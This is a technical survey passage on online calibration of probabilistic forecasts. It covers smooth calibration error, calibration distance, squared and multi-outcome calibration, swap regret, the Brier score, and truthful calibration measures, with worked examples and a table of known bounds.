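Over 1,000 rounds with 500 ones and 500 zeros, a forecaster who always states 1/2 has a calibration error of zero. Suppose she instead states 0.5000001 in round 1, 0.5000002 in round 2, and so on up to 0.5001. Every round now has its own bin, each residual is about 1/2 in size, and the error is about 500, even though the forecasts are practically the same as before. Qiao and Zheng (2024) use an example of this kind in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* to show that the calibration error is discontinuous.

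When forecasts are grouped into intervals, as they are in tests of classifiers, a tiny shift can still move a forecast near an edge into another group and make the error jump. There is also no agreed way to choose the intervals. Two other definitions of the error avoid the jump, and the best rate for both is now known to be $\sqrt T$.

### Smooth calibration error

The ordinary calibration error is the largest weighted sum of the residuals when each forecast p can have any weight f(p) between −1 and 1.

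The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008, allows only weights that change slowly:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)(y_t - p_t), \qquad |f(p) - f(p')| \le |p - p'|.$$

The weights must still lie between −1 and 1. In the example above, the weights of any two forecasts differ by less than 0.0001, so the positive and negative residuals almost cancel, and the smooth calibration error is below 0.1.

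The threshold adversary also forces much less error under this definition. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, it forced an ordinary error of 510 by answering every 0.49 with a one and every 0.51 with a zero. With 500 rounds in each bin, the residuals are 255 and −255. Slowly varying weights can differ by at most 0.02 between the two bins, so the smooth error is 255 × 0.02 = 5.1.

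### Calibration distance

The calibration distance measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{CalDist} = \min_q \sum_{t=1}^T |p_t - q_t|,$$

where q ranges over all sequences of forecasts that have zero calibration error on the same outcomes. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduced the idea for predictors that are tested on a population, and Qiao and Zheng adapted it to sequences. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, the cheapest repair is to change every forecast to 0.5. Each of the thousand forecasts moves by 0.01, so the distance is 10.

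The calibration distance is never larger than the ordinary calibration error. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of ones in its bin makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In each bin, this moves n(p) forecasts by the gap between frequency and forecast, for a total change of exactly |R(p)|. A smaller total change across all bins may be possible, because forecasts from different bins can move to a common value.

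A third measure, the lower calibration distance, also allows the repair to split a round and move its parts to different values. Suppose the forecaster states 0.49 twice and 0.51 twice, and each pair of rounds has one outcome of 1 and one of 0. An ordinary repair moves all four forecasts to 0.5, a total distance of 0.04. A repair with splitting can move 2 percent of the round with outcome 1 from 0.49 to 0.51, and 2 percent of the round with outcome 0 from 0.51 to 0.49. The frequency of 1s then matches the forecast exactly at both values, and the total distance is 0.0008.

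The lower distance is useful because it is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error. Qiao and Zheng proved that the calibration distance exceeds the lower distance by at most order $\sqrt T$, so a bound of order $\sqrt T$ on the smooth error also gives a bound of that order on the calibration distance. *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* (Wang and Yang, 2026) shows that the largest possible excess is of order $T^{1/3}$, between $T^{1/3}/1000$ and $41T^{1/3}$ once $T$ is at least 216. It also shows that the excess is never more than the number of distinct forecasts.

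### Reaching order √T without randomizing

Qiao and Zheng first proved that some forecaster keeps the expected calibration distance at order $\sqrt T$. Like Hart, they use the minimax theorem, but noise adds less to the error here. A forecaster who knows the conditional mean $e_t$ can round it to a very fine grid. Under the ordinary definition, the noise in the many bins would add up. Here the weights vary slowly, so neighbouring bins get almost the same weight and much of the noise cancels.

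The proof gives no practical method, and Qiao and Zheng left finding one as an open problem. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, solved it with a forecaster who needs only a few running totals and never randomizes. (Defensive forecasting also keeps the smooth error at order $\sqrt T$ without randomizing.)

The method starts from an imaginary forecaster who may choose between two neighbouring multiples of 1/m after seeing the outcome. The real forecaster keeps the imaginary one's residuals and does the following in each round:

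1. She finds two neighbouring grid points such that the lower one has a residual of zero or more and the upper one a residual of zero or less. Such a pair always exists, because the residual at 0 can't be negative and the residual at 1 can't be positive.
2. She states either of the two points.
3. Once the outcome is known, she records that the imaginary forecaster stated the upper point if it was 1 and the lower point if it was 0.

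Here are four rounds with m = 4, in which she picks the lowest suitable pair and states its lower point.

| Round | Pair | Real forecast | Outcome | Imaginary forecast | Its residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An outcome of 1 raises a residual that was zero or negative, and an outcome of 0 lowers a residual that was zero or positive. Each change is at most 1, so no residual ever exceeds 1 in absolute value. The grid has m + 1 points, so the imaginary forecaster's calibration error and calibration distance are both at most m + 1.

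The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m per round. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{CalDist} \le \frac{T}{m} + m + 1,$$

which equals $2\sqrt T + 1$ when $m = \sqrt T$. For a million rounds the distance is at most 2,001, or about 0.002 per round. The bound has no hidden constant and holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary sees each forecast first. On some sequences, the same forecaster's ordinary calibration error is at least half a million, as it is for any deterministic method.

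### Why fair coins force so little smooth error

Qiao and Zheng found that when the outcomes are fair coin tosses, a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair can keep the expected calibration distance at order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. She starts with 1/2 and then adjusts her forecasts slightly to offset the residual left so far. If she always stated 1/2, the total residual would typically be of order $\sqrt T$.

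The forecaster can shade her forecasts in progressively shorter stages. In a game of a million tosses, she states 1/2 for the first 500,000. Suppose this leaves a residual of 350, a typical size. For the next 250,000 tosses she states 0.5014, which is 1/2 plus 350/250,000. The residual of the new bin is −350 plus new noise.

The ordinary calibration error would include both residuals in full, about 700 in total. The smooth error includes at most 350 × 0.0014, or about 0.5, because the two forecasts are so close. The new noise is typically about 250, and she offsets it in the same way during the next 125,000 tosses. Each stage is half as long as the last and adds about 0.5 to the smooth error. After about twenty stages the smooth error is around 10, compared with about 400 if she had always stated 1/2.

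This forecaster uses only about $\log_2 T$ different values, so her calibration distance is also small.

Qiao and Zheng's adversary tosses fair coins until the distance from calibration reaches order $T^{1/3}$, then repeats whichever outcome preserves it. This gave a lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$, which left a gap between it and the $\sqrt T$ upper bound.

### An adversary whose coin follows the residual

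Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 by making shading more expensive. Let S be the sum of all residuals so far, and let $r = \sqrt T/3$. While S is smaller than r in size, the adversary tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability

$$q = \frac12 + \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{4r}.$$

Once |S| reaches r, the adversary plays 1 forever if S is positive and 0 forever if S is negative. From then on |S| can't shrink, and the smooth error is at least |S| because a constant weight of 1 or −1 is allowed.

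To avoid this, the forecaster must move S back towards zero, which she can do only by stating values further from 1/2 than q. We can detect this with the slowly varying weight 1/2 − p. Let A be the sum of $(1/2 - p_t)(y_t - p_t)$.

Suppose T is 900, so λ = 1/40, and S is currently 4. The adversary's coin has probability 0.6. If the forecaster states 0.61, S falls by 0.01 on average, and A rises by 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.0011. With a fair coin, she could reduce S by the same amount by stating 0.51, and A would rise by only 0.0001.

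The lower bound follows from adding two expected changes. Given the history and the forecast p, one round changes A on average by

$$\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)(q-p) = (q-p)^2 - \lambda S(q-p),$$

and changes S² on average by

$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 + 2S(q-p).$$

The last term is the one the forecaster needs to make negative. Multiplying the second change by λ/2 and adding it to the first cancels the terms in S(q − p), leaving

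$$\left(1+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)(q-p)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,q(1-q) \;\ge\; \tfrac{3\lambda}{32}.$$

The inequality holds because q stays between 1/4 and 3/4, so q(1 − q) is at least 3/16. Therefore A + λS²/2 rises by at least 3λ/32 per round on average, whatever the forecaster states.

Two steps turn this into a bound on the smooth error:

1. Let m be the mean of the larger of |S| and A + |S|/2 at the end of the coin-tossing phase. The smooth error is at least this large, because 1 − p and −p are also slowly varying weights, and the constant outcomes afterwards don't reduce their sums. Since λS² is at most |S|, m is at least 3λ/32 times the expected length of the phase. That factor equals $9/(128\sqrt T)$.
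2. S reaches the threshold r with probability at most m/r, which is $3m/\sqrt T$. Otherwise the phase lasts for all T rounds, so its expected length is at least $T - 3m\sqrt T$.

Together they give $m \ge \tfrac{9}{128}\sqrt T - \tfrac{27}{128}m$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{smCE}] \ge \frac{9}{155}\sqrt T.$$

The calibration distance is at least half the smooth error, so its lower bound is $\tfrac{9}{310}\sqrt T$. Both bounds also hold with an oblivious adversary. The rate is therefore known, but the constant is not. For a million rounds, the best possible calibration distance is between 29 and 2,001.

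### Squared calibration error

Another common variant squares the gap between frequency and forecast in each bin. In terms of the residuals, the squared calibration error is

$$\mathrm{SQ} = \sum_p \frac{R(p)^2}{n(p)},$$

which is T times Foster and Vohra's squared score. In the ten-round game from the first section it is 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.46. It still treats every distinct forecast as a separate bin, so it has the same discontinuity as the ordinary error.

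The best known upper bound is much smaller than for the ordinary error, because large bins contribute less noise. In a bin with n rounds, noise leaves a residual of order $\sqrt n$, and squaring it and dividing by n gives a constant. With N bins the noise adds up to order N. Rounding to a grid of width 1/N leaves a gap of at most about 1/N, which adds at most order $T/N^2$ over the game. As Liu and colleagues note, the total is then of order

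$$N + \frac{T}{N^2},$$

up to logarithms. With $N = T^{1/3}$, both parts are of order $T^{1/3}$.

*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) reached this rate by treating calibration as a regret problem. Suppose the forecaster's loss each round is the squared loss (y − p)². Her swap regret is the most she could have lowered her total loss by replacing each forecast value after the game, using the same replacement every time that value occurred. The best replacement for p is the frequency of ones in its bin, which lowers the loss by exactly R(p)²/n(p). The swap regret therefore equals the squared calibration error. In the ten-round game, replacing 0.3 with 0.4 lowers the squared loss in that bin by 0.05, from 1.25 to 1.20.

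The algorithm keeps the swap regret small by running a separate learning procedure for each grid point to find a better forecast to replace that point. It rounds each procedure's suggestion at random to a neighbouring grid point. It then draws its forecast from a distribution that stays the same if every grid point is replaced by its rounded suggestion. Because the squared loss is curved, each procedure has regret of order only $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for a general loss.

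Their bound uses the probabilities with which the forecaster draws each forecast, not the forecasts she actually draws. In *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) proved the same $T^{1/3}$ rate, up to logarithms, for the actual forecasts with high probability. They describe this as the first bound below order $\sqrt T$ for the usual squared error, although Liu and colleagues also credit Foster and Hart's work on calibeating with the $T^{1/3}$ rate. Later in 2025, Hu and colleagues gave another algorithm that also works when the gap is raised to a higher power. For a power $r$ of at least 2, the exponent of $T$ is $1/(r + 1)$.

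An exponent of 1/3 looks like a great improvement over 2/3, but it describes the same accuracy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_p \sqrt{n(p)}\cdot\frac{|R(p)|}{\sqrt{n(p)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_p n(p)}\;\sqrt{\sum_p \frac{R(p)^2}{n(p)}} = \sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{SQ}}.$$

If SQ is of order $T^{1/3}$, the right side is of order $\sqrt{T \cdot T^{1/3}} = T^{2/3}$, the classical bound. For example, a squared error of 100 after a million rounds gives a mean squared gap of 0.0001. The root-mean-square gap is then 0.01, so the ordinary error is at most 10,000.

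The same inequality turns lower bounds for the ordinary error into lower bounds for the squared one. An ordinary error of order $T^{0.54389}$ implies a squared error of at least order $T^{2 \times 0.54389 - 1} \approx T^{0.0878}$. Liu and colleagues list this exponent as 0.086 and know of no better lower bound. The gap between this exponent and the upper bound's 1/3 is wider than the gap for the ordinary error. The recent forecasters with ordinary-error exponents below 2/3 don't narrow it, because an upper bound on the ordinary error implies only the same upper bound on the squared error, which is weaker than $T^{1/3}$.

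A forecaster may also have to use round numbers, such as chances of rain in multiples of 5 percent. For this case, Fishelson and colleagues compare each forecast with the allowed value nearest to the frequency in its bin. For multiples of ε, they bound this version of the squared error by the larger of $T^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, up to logarithms. With a million rounds and multiples of 5 percent, that is about 220, while rounding the forecasts of an unrestricted method would give about 2,500.

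### Calibration within groups

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated both on the coast and inland, if her errors in the two regions offset each other. Multicalibration requires small errors within each of several groups of rounds. The forecaster sees a context, such as the region or the season, before each forecast. The error for a group is the ordinary calibration error counting only that group's rounds, and the multicalibration error is the largest error of any group.

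A group may also depend on the forecast itself. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* uses three groups of this kind, and the adversary even tells the forecaster the true probability x of a 1 before each round. The probabilities cycle through about $T^{1/3}$ evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. For a small margin η, the groups are:

- rounds on which the forecast is at least η above x
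- rounds on which the forecast is at least η below x
- rounds on which the forecast is within η of x.

Without groups, the forecaster could state 1/2 every time and keep her error at order $\sqrt T$. The groups separate her forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. Every forecast in either group adds at least η to that group's error on average, and nothing in the group offsets it.

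If she stays close to the truth instead, she can't avoid the noise. With a million rounds, 100 different probabilities and η = 0.002, each probability occurs 10,000 times, and stating it honestly leaves a residual of about 37 on average. Shifting those forecasts by up to 0.002 can offset at most 20 of this, which leaves an average of at least 17 per bin, or 1,700 over the 100 bins. If she is dishonest in half of the rounds, the first two groups together contribute at least 500,000 × 0.002 = 1,000.

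In general η is of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the forecaster has an error of order $T^{2/3}$ in at least one group. This matches the known upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. The exponent for the ordinary error is below two-thirds because rounding errors cancel, and these groups prevent that cancellation.

If the groups depend only on the context and their number is fixed, the exponent is the same as for ordinary calibration, because the forecaster can run a separate ordinary forecaster for each combination of groups that a round can belong to. With three groups, there are at most eight combinations. This doesn't work if the groups depend on the forecast, because she would need to know the forecast before choosing which forecaster to run. It also fails if the number of groups grows with the horizon. A family of about $(\log T)^3$ groups that depend only on the context again forces an error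 of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Upper bounds grow roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) also gives a $T^{2/3}$ bound for a stricter version that replaces the groups with bounded linear functions of the context and allows a different function for each bin. The best previous exponent for this version was 7/8.

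### More than two outcomes

With n possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of n probabilities. All rounds with the same list form a bin, and each bin's residual has one entry per outcome. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. For two outcomes, this is twice the error used so far, since any error about rain comes with an equally large error about no rain.

With a grid of forecasts, as in Mannor and Stoltz's method, the total error over $T$ rounds with $n$ outcomes grows roughly as $T^{n/(n+1)}$, so reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{n+1}$ rounds. For ten outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{11}$ rounds.

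Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a forecaster whose required number of rounds grows only as a power of n when ε is fixed. The forecaster keeps about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ simple forecasting rules and picks one at random each round. Each rule uses the outcome frequencies in a recent window as its forecast, with windows ranging from very long to very short.

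The proof uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the frequencies in a long window predict the next part of that window badly, the outcomes must differ a lot between parts, so the parts have lower entropy on average than the whole window. The entropy starts at no more than log n and can't fall below zero, so the drop must be small for most window lengths. Averaged over all the rules, the error is of order ε.

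Each window is about $1/\varepsilon^4$ times as long as the next shorter one, so the number of rounds is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\right)^{\log n/\varepsilon^2} = n^{\,4\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exponent of n is large, about 11 for ε = 0.5 and over 900 for ε = 0.1. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, the grid is far better. Peng's method is better when there are many outcomes and the accuracy is modest. For 50,000 outcomes and ε = 0.5, it needs about $10^{52}$ rounds and the grid needs about $10^{15{,}000}$, ignoring constants, though both are impractical.

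Peng also proved that any method needs at least about $n^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, up to smaller factors in the exponent. The adversary divides the game into stretches and in each one gives a fixed share of the probability to one randomly chosen outcome. To correct an old residual, the forecaster must repeat an old forecast, which puts that share on an outcome that no longer occurs. The adversary repeats this construction inside every stretch with new outcomes. The bound implies that no forecaster can guarantee a total error of the form $n^c\,T^{1-\delta}$ with positive constants c and δ that don't depend on n.

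*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) extended Peng's approach to other sets of forecasts and other ways of measuring the residuals. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) reduced the number of rounds to $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ with a simpler method. The forecaster averages all past outcomes with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent, and stores the result. She then draws one of her stored averages at random, using the same weights.

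Suppose it rained on the first two days and was dry on the third. The weights sum to 23/15, so the new average gives dry weather a probability of 15/23, or about 0.65, and rain about 0.35. Her forecast for the fourth day is this average with probability 0.65, the previous one with probability 0.22 and the first one with probability 0.13. She doesn't need to choose a horizon or an accuracy in advance.

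The same method handles many yes-or-no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities. If each bin's error is defined as the largest error for any city, the method needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. All earlier bounds for this problem were exponential in d.

These methods help when the number of outcomes is large and the accuracy is fixed. If the number of outcomes is fixed and the horizon grows, the grid still gives the better rate. According to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026), the best known exponent in that case approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows, and an exponent that stayed a fixed distance below 1 would be a breakthrough. Peng's lower bound doesn't rule out such an exponent, because the constant factor could grow faster than any power of n.

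When forecasts must also be calibrated within groups, the best possible exponent is known. Huang and colleagues show that it is n/(n + 1), up to logarithmic factors, for a suitable family of groups. Their forecaster does better when the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. For instance, if each day's probabilities are a mixture of two fixed weather patterns, they all lie on a line, and the exponent is 2/3 however many kinds of weather there are.

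### The best known bounds

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and includes constants only where a source gives them explicitly. The first six rows are for two outcomes. All rows except the last give the total error after T rounds.

| Measure | An adversary can force | A forecaster can guarantee | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration error | $T^{0.54389}$ | $T^{0.662942288}$ | Dagan and colleagues; Dai and Fishelson |
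| Smooth calibration error | $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Ji and Gu; Qiao and Zheng |
| Calibration distance | $\tfrac{9}{310}\sqrt T$ | $2\sqrt T + 1$ | Ji and Gu; Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |
| Squared calibration error | $T^{0.0877}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | Liu and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| Ordinary error within three groups that depend on the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* |
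| Ordinary error within about $(\log T)^3$ groups that depend only on the context | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* |
| Ordinary error within groups, n outcomes | $T^{n/(n+1)}$ | $T^{n/(n+1)}$ | Huang and colleagues |
| Rounds needed for an average error of ε, n outcomes | $n^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ | $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | Peng; Fishelson and Mohri |

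## What a small calibration error says about the forecasts

Over a million days, Foster's algorithm keeps the expected average calibration error at or below 0.015 without any knowledge of the weather. So an error that small doesn't show whether a forecaster understands the weather or is only correcting her past mistakes.

### Passing the test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's theorem raised this problem in the 1990s. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude from the theorem that the calibration score is the wrong way to identify experts. In *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues likewise argue that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures.

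*The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (Recht, 2026) applies the argument to people with good forecasting records. Successful forecasters often advise others to find a class of similar past events, start from its base rate, adjust for new information, and use their calibration record to check the adjustments. Recht points out that a computer program could follow this advice without any expertise in the subject. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict it to some extent, but successful prediction doesn't prove understanding.

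A large calibration error is still a reason to distrust the forecasts, even though a small one doesn't prove that the forecaster is an expert. Foster and Hart stress that calibration remains useful despite this limit. It mainly helps people who have to act on the forecasts and know nothing else about the outcome.

### A bound for people who act on the forecasts

Suppose a commuter reads the forecast each morning and then chooses an action, such as taking an umbrella. Action a costs ℓ(a, 1) if it rains and ℓ(a, 0) if it doesn't, and all costs lie between 0 and 1. If the probability of rain is q, the expected loss is

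$$L(a,q) = q\,\ell(a,1) + (1-q)\,\ell(a,0).$$

The commuter trusts the forecast p and takes the action a that minimizes L(a, p). Swap regret is again the loss he would have avoided with the best replacement in hindsight, but here he replaces the action he took for each forecast. His swap regret is at most twice the calibration error.

To prove this, take a bin with forecast p, n rounds and a frequency of ones f. Any action b, used throughout the bin, costs exactly n·L(b, f). If a is the commuter's action, his extra loss per round compared with b is

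$$L(a,f)-L(b,f) = \bigl[L(a,f)-L(a,p)\bigr] + \bigl[L(a,p)-L(b,p)\bigr] + \bigl[L(b,p)-L(b,f)\bigr].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because a is the best action for p. The first bracket equals (f − p)(ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)), which is at most |f − p| because the two costs differ by at most 1. The same bound holds for the last bracket. The extra loss in the bin is therefore at most 2n|f − p| = 2|R(p)|, and adding up the bins gives

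$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

In the ten-round game from the first section, the calibration error was 1.8, so the bound is 3.6. Suppose the commuter's loss is 0.35 when he carries an umbrella and 1 when he gets wet. He leaves the umbrella at home on the five days with a forecast of 0.3 and gets wet twice, for a loss of 2. Carrying it on all five days would have given a loss of 1.75. His choices on the other days were the best for their bins, so his swap regret is only 0.25.

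Other losses come close to the bound. Suppose someone guesses each day whether it will rain and loses 1 for each wrong guess. The forecast is 0.49 on 100 days, and it rains on 60 of them. Someone who follows the forecast guesses "dry" every time and loses 60, while guessing "rain" every time would have lost 40. The swap regret is 20 and the calibration error is 11. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states the bound without the factor of 2, but this example shows that the factor is needed for losses that range from 0 to 1.

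The forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's losses, so the bound covers all users of the forecasts at once. With Foster's algorithm, each user's expected swap regret over a million days is at most 30,000, or 0.03 per day.

A small smooth calibration error gives no such protection. In the earlier example with a thousand forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, it rained after every 0.49 and stayed dry after every 0.51. The smooth error was only 5.1, but someone who always guessed the outcome with the higher forecast probability would have been wrong every day. Reversing the guesses would have avoided 1,000 mistakes, slightly less than twice the ordinary error of 510.

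### Measuring the decision loss directly

According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when they leave no swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret is therefore a natural measure of calibration error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduced the calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1.

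U-calibration is a less demanding measure. It compares the user with someone who takes the same action in every round, whatever the forecast, and again considers the worst decision problem. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, propose a related measure called step calibration error:

$$\max_{\alpha}\,\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t\le\alpha}(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|.$$

A person with two possible actions switches from one to the other at some threshold α, so step calibration error adds up the residuals of all forecasts on one side of α. In the ten-round game, the residuals at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, which gives running sums of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The step calibration error is the largest of these sums, 1.0, compared with an ordinary error of 1.8.

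Qiao and Zhao show that a forecaster can keep the expected step calibration error at order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ against an adaptive adversary. They also list calibration decision loss among the measures that a forecaster can keep to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. An adversary can force a larger ordinary calibration error, of order $T^{0.54389}$. A small ordinary error is enough to protect users but isn't necessary, because a forecaster who cares only about users' decisions can guarantee a better rate.

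### What calibration leaves out

Swap regret compares the user only with people who see the same forecasts. Suppose it rains every day in the first half of the year and never in the second. A forecaster who always says 50 percent and one who predicts each day's weather correctly are both perfectly calibrated over the year. With the umbrella costs above, a commuter who follows the first forecaster carries the umbrella every day, at an average cost of 0.35. A commuter who follows the second carries it only on rainy days, at an average cost of 0.175.

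The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It does distinguish these forecasters. In a bin with forecast p and frequency f,

$$\sum (y_t-p)^2 = \sum (y_t-f)^2 + n(f-p)^2,$$

because the differences between the outcomes and their own mean f sum to zero, which removes the cross term. The first sum on the right equals n·f(1 − f). Adding up the bins and dividing by T gives

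$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}} + \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

The calibration part is Foster and Vohra's squared score. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within a bin, so it is small when the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. In the ten-round game, the refinement part is 0.22 and the calibration part is 0.046, which add up to a Brier score of 0.266.

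For the year with rain only in the first half, the table also includes a forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance of rain while it is raining and 25 percent afterwards.

| Forecasts | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100%, then 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75%, then 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Only the third forecaster is miscalibrated, but her forecasts are much more informative than a constant 50 percent. Her bins separate the days perfectly by outcome, and only the probabilities assigned to the bins are wrong.

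Refinement isn't a good test by itself either. A forecaster who states a slightly different number every day puts each outcome in its own bin, which makes the refinement part zero. This doesn't improve her Brier score, because the calibration part rises by as much as the refinement part falls.

Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which, unlike the calibration error, can't always be made small. If rain is a fair coin toss, no forecaster can have an expected Brier score below 1/4. But a forecaster who recognizes a pattern in the weather can do better. Suppose that rain usually lasts exactly two days. After the first rainy day, a second follows with probability 0.9, and after the second, the rain stops with probability 0.9. If a forecaster puts these two situations in separate bins, the outcomes in each bin have a variance of only 0.09.

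Recht objects that forecasters can also do well on such scores without a model of the world. Both claims can be true, because the guarantees for the Brier score are relative. A mechanical method can nearly match the best rule in a class chosen beforehand. If the class contains the rule "same weather as yesterday", the method can do very well in the year with two halves, without any meteorology. Unlike a small calibration error, a low Brier score shows that the forecasts carry information about the outcomes, even if a mechanical method produced them.

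### When telling the truth raises the error

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes lower her calibration error by stating different ones. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example in which the rounds come in blocks of three. The first outcome in each block is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1.

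A truthful forecaster states 1/2, 0 and 1. Over 3,000 rounds she states 1/2 for a thousand coin tosses, and chance leaves an expected error of about 12.6. Another forecaster, who also knows the pattern, can avoid any error:

- If the toss gives 1, she states 1/2 again in the second round, where she knows the outcome will be 0, and then states 1.
- If the toss gives 0, she states 0 in the second round and 1/2 in the third, where she knows the outcome will be 1.

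In each block she forecasts 1/2 twice and each outcome follows once, so her calibration error is exactly zero. The second time, she knows the outcome but still claims to be unsure, which doubles her total squared error from 250 to 500. Qiao and Valiant's adversary has to guard against forecasters repairing old errors in this way.

Haghtalab and colleagues list a gap between truthful and strategic forecasts that can grow in proportion to T. A small change to the example produces such a gap. Suppose the probability of the first outcome differs slightly from block to block, say 0.50001, then 0.50002, and so on. The truthful forecaster now has a separate bin for every toss, so her error over 3,000 rounds is about 500. The strategic forecaster can keep stating 1/2 and still have no error.

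The problem also arises when a forecaster has to state all her probabilities before seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. For a thousand events, a forecaster who ignores what she knows and always states 0.5 has an expected calibration error of about 12.6. Stating the true probabilities gives about 480, because nearly every event falls in its own bin. Rounding them to the nearest tenth lowers the error to about 27, which is still about twice the error from always stating 0.5.

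The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because stating the true probability always minimizes its expected value. But it isn't a measure of calibration, since even the right forecast for a fair coin has a score of 1/4.

Hartline and colleagues construct a truthful measure of calibration for forecasts made all at once. For each threshold, it splits the forecasts into those below the threshold and those at or above it, squares the total residual of each group, and adds the two squares. The measure is the average of this sum over all thresholds, divided by T². The expected value of each square is the group's squared bias plus the variance of its outcomes. The two variances have the same sum whatever the forecasts are, so the forecaster can lower only the bias, and forecasting the true probabilities makes it zero.

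A forecaster who sees outcomes as she goes can choose later forecasts to offset past errors. For this case, Haghtalab and colleagues toss a fair coin for each round to decide whether it counts, compute the smooth calibration error on the rounds that do, and average over the tosses. The forecaster can't know which past errors count, so she gains little from offsetting them. Reporting the probabilities she believes is then within a constant factor of the best strategy, and a deterministic forecaster can keep the measure at order $\sqrt T$ against an adversary.

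This measure doesn't protect people who act on the forecasts, and Qiao and Zhao prove that protecting them conflicts with giving truthful forecasts a low error. Suppose a measure bounds every user's regret and stays at order $\sqrt T$ for a forecaster who states 1/2 for fair coins. Then for some source of outcomes, truthful forecasts have an error of order $T$ while other forecasts achieve order $\sqrt T$. The conflict mostly disappears if each true probability includes a little random noise. The step calibration error, computed on a random half of the rounds, then protects users and is truthful up to a small factor.

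### Correcting an existing forecaster online

A forecaster with knowledge of the outcomes could guarantee calibration by running Foster's algorithm, but she would have to ignore what she knows. Online recalibration instead takes her forecasts as input and is designed to calibrate them while keeping the information they contain.

Kuleshov and Ermon first described this method in 2016 and published it in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2017). They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and run a separate calibration algorithm for each. When the original forecast falls in an interval, that interval's algorithm supplies the new forecast. The method therefore calibrates forecasts near 0.3 separately from forecasts near 0.7.

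The method preserves accuracy only if accuracy is measured by a score that is best on average when the forecaster states the true probabilities, which holds for squared error but not for absolute error. If the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1 forever, a calibrated forecaster without further information ends up stating 1/3, and its average absolute error is about 0.44. Always stating 0 gives an average absolute error of 0.33, so calibration makes the forecasts worse by that measure.

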